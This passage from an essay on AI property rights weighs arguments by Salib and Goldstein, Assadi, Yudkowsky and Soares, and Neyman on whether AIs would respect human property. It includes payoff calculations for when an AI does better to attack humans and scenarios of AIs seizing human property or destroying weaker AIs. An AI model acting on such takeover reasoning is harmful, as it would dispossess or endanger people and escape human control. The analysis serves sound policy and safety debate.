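Courts can enforce small contracts, though. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up. Suppose such trades are worth 1 a year to each side, and there is a 10% chance each year that they end for good. Their total worth to each side is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Peace is now worth 13 to each side if the other keeps it too, while attacking is worth 5. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so trade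 makes peace stable but doesn't rule out war. Salib and Goldstein themselves say these rights are not a panacea.

The argument works only if people have something to sell. If an AI's gain from trade with humans fell to 0.1 a year, the trades would be worth only 1 to it in total and peace would be worth 4, so it would do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could keep a comparative advantage even if AI systems were better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either doing chip design worth £1,000 or inspecting ten power lines. If a person can inspect one line an hour, the AI gains by paying them anything up to £100 per inspection. But this depends on the AI's time being scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for £20 an hour, it won't pay a person more than £2 per inspection.

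The proposal also conflicts with one feature of law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) identifies the central innovation of O'Keefe and colleagues as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Salib and Goldstein think duties without rights can't deter an AI, because it has nothing to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues could answer that they intend to build AI agents that are motivated to obey the law, though deterrence matters more if that attempt fails.

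### Fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, wants to give AI systems similar rights, but his argument doesn't require people to do any useful work. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Every complex economy depends on secure property.
2. Property is secure mainly because people expect one another to respect it, not because owners are strong or well liked.
3. AIs that owned property under human law would depend on the same expectation.
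4. If they seized everything humans own, each AI would have to fear that it might be next, and the others would work and invest less.
5. The AIs have no better rule to switch to about who keeps their property.
6. So they would do better to leave human property alone.

For the first premise, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private trade and much private property between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though Russia was also fighting a civil war. For the second, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property. They could amend the constitution to make this legal, and Alaska couldn't defeat them in a war. He thinks the main reason is that no state would feel safe afterwards.

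Assadi also denies that respect for property is an innate human value, and cites hunter-gatherers who punish a hunter for keeping his kill. This overstates the case, since the Ju/'hoansi recognised individual owners of arrows and beads. But his argument is stronger if property is largely a convention, because AIs would then respect it for the same reason the herders respect the dry river bed, whether or not they share any other human values.

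The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Assadi considers three rival rules for who could own property: only a single superintelligence, only beings with superhuman powers of coordination, or only AIs. The first would require one AI to pull far ahead of all the others. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could cause this at 5 to 10%, though he admits the evidence is noisy. His argument against the second is that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they have secrets or can't bind their future selves. He thinks the third would be tempting mainly if people denied AIs rights, because "AIs against humans" would then be an obvious way to divide the world.

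### Leaving humans out

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another rule. The AIs could take property from everyone who produces nothing and let everyone who does some useful work keep theirs. A working AI would then have no reason to think its own property would be taken next.

Assadi replied that any AI may stop being useful when better ones arrive. It would then have savings and no job, like the humans, so it has a reason to oppose the rule now. Filan accepted that this works if progress continues, but wondered whether developers might build AIs that are easier to upgrade than people. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too.

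They also discussed a group of top AIs that never become obsolete and do 60% of the work. Assadi thought that seizing human property might still cost this group too much, because weaker AIs would fear for their own property and demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could destroy the weaker ones and use their computers to run copies of themselves.

Suppose an AI owns property worth 100, would gain 20 from seizing what humans own, and has a 90% chance of becoming obsolete while it still cares about its property. If q is the chance that taking from humans leads to taking from obsolete AIs, the AI's expected loss from the seizure is 0.9 × 100 × q = 90q, so it should refrain if q is more than about 22%. Assadi's reply shows why AIs might expect to become obsolete, but they would also have to believe that seizures would extend from humans to obsolete AIs.

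*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could easily honour one another's property while ignoring ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge an AI's honesty by how it treats humans. Or they could jointly build a new AI that represented all of them.

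The supplement compares human ownership of most of the world's wealth to a city where mice legally own nearly everything. The arrangement wouldn't last, though nobody could predict when the human residents would take over.

Assadi's essay answers some of this. He notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party to a jointly built AI could hide a back door in it. The comparison with hens is also poor in one respect. A farmer's wealth doesn't depend on hens owning property, whereas AIs that had grown up inside the human economy would hold shares and debts whose value depended on humans' property titles. They would have to untangle these holdings before they could leave humans out.

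But people have drawn such a line before. In the 1830s the United States government drove the Cherokees from their land. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its promises. Yet the settlers went on respecting one another's titles while they took Cherokee farms, and the American property system didn't collapse. This counts against Assadi's fourth premise, and it suggests that q can be quite low when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else.

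### An enforcer has to take sides

AIs might not respect conventional boundaries of their own accord, but one AI could enforce them on everybody. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) of this kind. Several powers, perhaps led by the United States and China, would jointly build an AI with the narrow job of keeping the peace. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of dangerous rivals to itself, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone.

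That example is easy because hardly anyone disputes that Poland belongs to the Poles. Taiwan has its own government and army, but China claims it as a province. Neyman suggests that China might not agree unless the AI's instructions make an explicit exception for Taiwan, which he would regret. A commenter asked what the AI would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The officers are doing their job if Taiwan is part of China, and starting an invasion if it isn't. The AI would side with Taiwan if it stopped them and with China if it stood aside, especially if it also kept Taiwan's allies from intervening.

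Neyman suggests several ways to resolve unclear cases. A human court could decide, the AI could simulate what a panel of people would agree on, or the AI could work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. That bargain would favour China over Taiwan regardless of the merits of China's claim. Neyman cites the drafting of the US Constitution, including its deal over the slave trade, as evidence that rivals can compromise on hard questions. But Taiwan's 23 million people might have no say in a bargain between world powers, just as enslaved people had no say in the slave trade deal.

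The date the AI starts work also matters. Another commenter observed that war is now the last resort in disputes between states, so if the AI bans war, much depends on what the parties fall back on instead. Bargaining theory calls this fallback the disagreement point. If it is the existing borders, whoever holds disputed land on the starting date can keep it by refusing to negotiate.

Changing the AI's duties would take a consensus of the major powers, so each of them could block a change. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for AIs that would enforce property rights between star systems. If their code is too broad and too hard to update, it could close off moral progress. If it is too easy to update, somebody will rewrite it for their own benefit. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs could enforce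 only a narrow code, though even a narrow code can include a boundary that people dispute.

### A reservoir across a disputed border

Suppose a river marked the border between two countries, Westland and Eastland, until a flood in 1950 moved it two kilometres west. Westland says the border is still where the river used to run, and Eastland says it moved with the river. About 400 families farm the land in between, with Eastland title deeds. A Westland city of 200,000 people is running short of water, and its water company, which has a valid Westland permit, asks an AI to build a reservoir that would flood most of this land. The AI can give two years' notice, so everyone can leave before the flooding.

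If an AI protected only bodies and minds, people would keep their land only while they occupied it, as the butterflies do. The AI could go ahead with the reservoir once everyone had left. If one farmer stayed in her kitchen, she could stop it, because the water would kill her and the AI couldn't carry her out against her will. Neighbours who had obeyed the notice would lose their farms without compensation.

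A law-following AI would find that the project is legal in Westland and a serious crime in Eastland. Predicting what a court would decide wouldn't help, because each country's courts would probably accept their own government's view of the border. The International Court of Justice could settle the dispute, but only if both countries agreed. If the AI refused to break either country's law, any state could block a neighbour's dam by publishing a map that claims the site.

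Practice favours Eastland, whose police patrol the strip and whose officials collect taxes there. But Westland has protested every year since 1950, partly to prevent this practice from becoming a precedent. Nobody has flooded the valley before, so custom may help settle who can plough there without helping to settle whether a city's need for water could justify a reservoir.

If the AI asked all 400 farming families and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. A majority vote would make agreement much easier but would override the families who cared most. The two governments could also make a deal without asking any of the families.

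Owning property might make the AI less willing to help with a plain theft, because a stake in the property system gives it a reason to keep that system stable. But either answer about who owns the strip could keep the system stable. This AI might also own shares in the water company, and other AIs might see the reservoir as Westland using its own land. A night watchman would have to decide whether Westland's bulldozers were an invasion.

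Whichever approach the developers choose, they have to specify whose convention counts, as of when, who may waive it and who settles disputes.

| Approach | Whose convention | As of when | Who may waive it | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and minds | None for skin, but somebody's for safe doses and for access to food | Now | The person concerned | Whoever sets the limits |
| Law | A named state's, and a list of which laws | The day the AI acts, with limits on its power to change the law first | Whoever that law names | A named court, which both sides accept |
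| Practice | A group of a stated size | A period before the AI's own conduct affected the practice | Whoever the group treats as the holder | The group's own elders or officials, if it has any |
| Consent | Borrowed from law or practice | Before the crossing, and until someone withdraws consent | The holders, all together or by a stated majority | Someone other than the AI and its client |
| A stake for AIs | The property system that the AIs join | The day they join | Owners, by sale or gift | Courts that the AIs have reason to obey |

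For the reservoir, a reasonable combination would treat the families as holders of their farms whichever country the strip belongs to, pay them if they have to leave, and send the border question to arbitrators whom both governments choose. The AI would wait for the ruling, since it could still build the dam next year but couldn't easily restore the valley after flooding it. D'Alessandro's argument for putting safety before morality supports waiting, because precautions are usually reversible and the worst harms often aren't.

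Waiting also favors Eastland, because it keeps the strip while the city remains short of water. Eastland would therefore have a reason to prolong the arbitration. The developers would also need to set a deadline and decide what the AI should do if there is no ruling by then.
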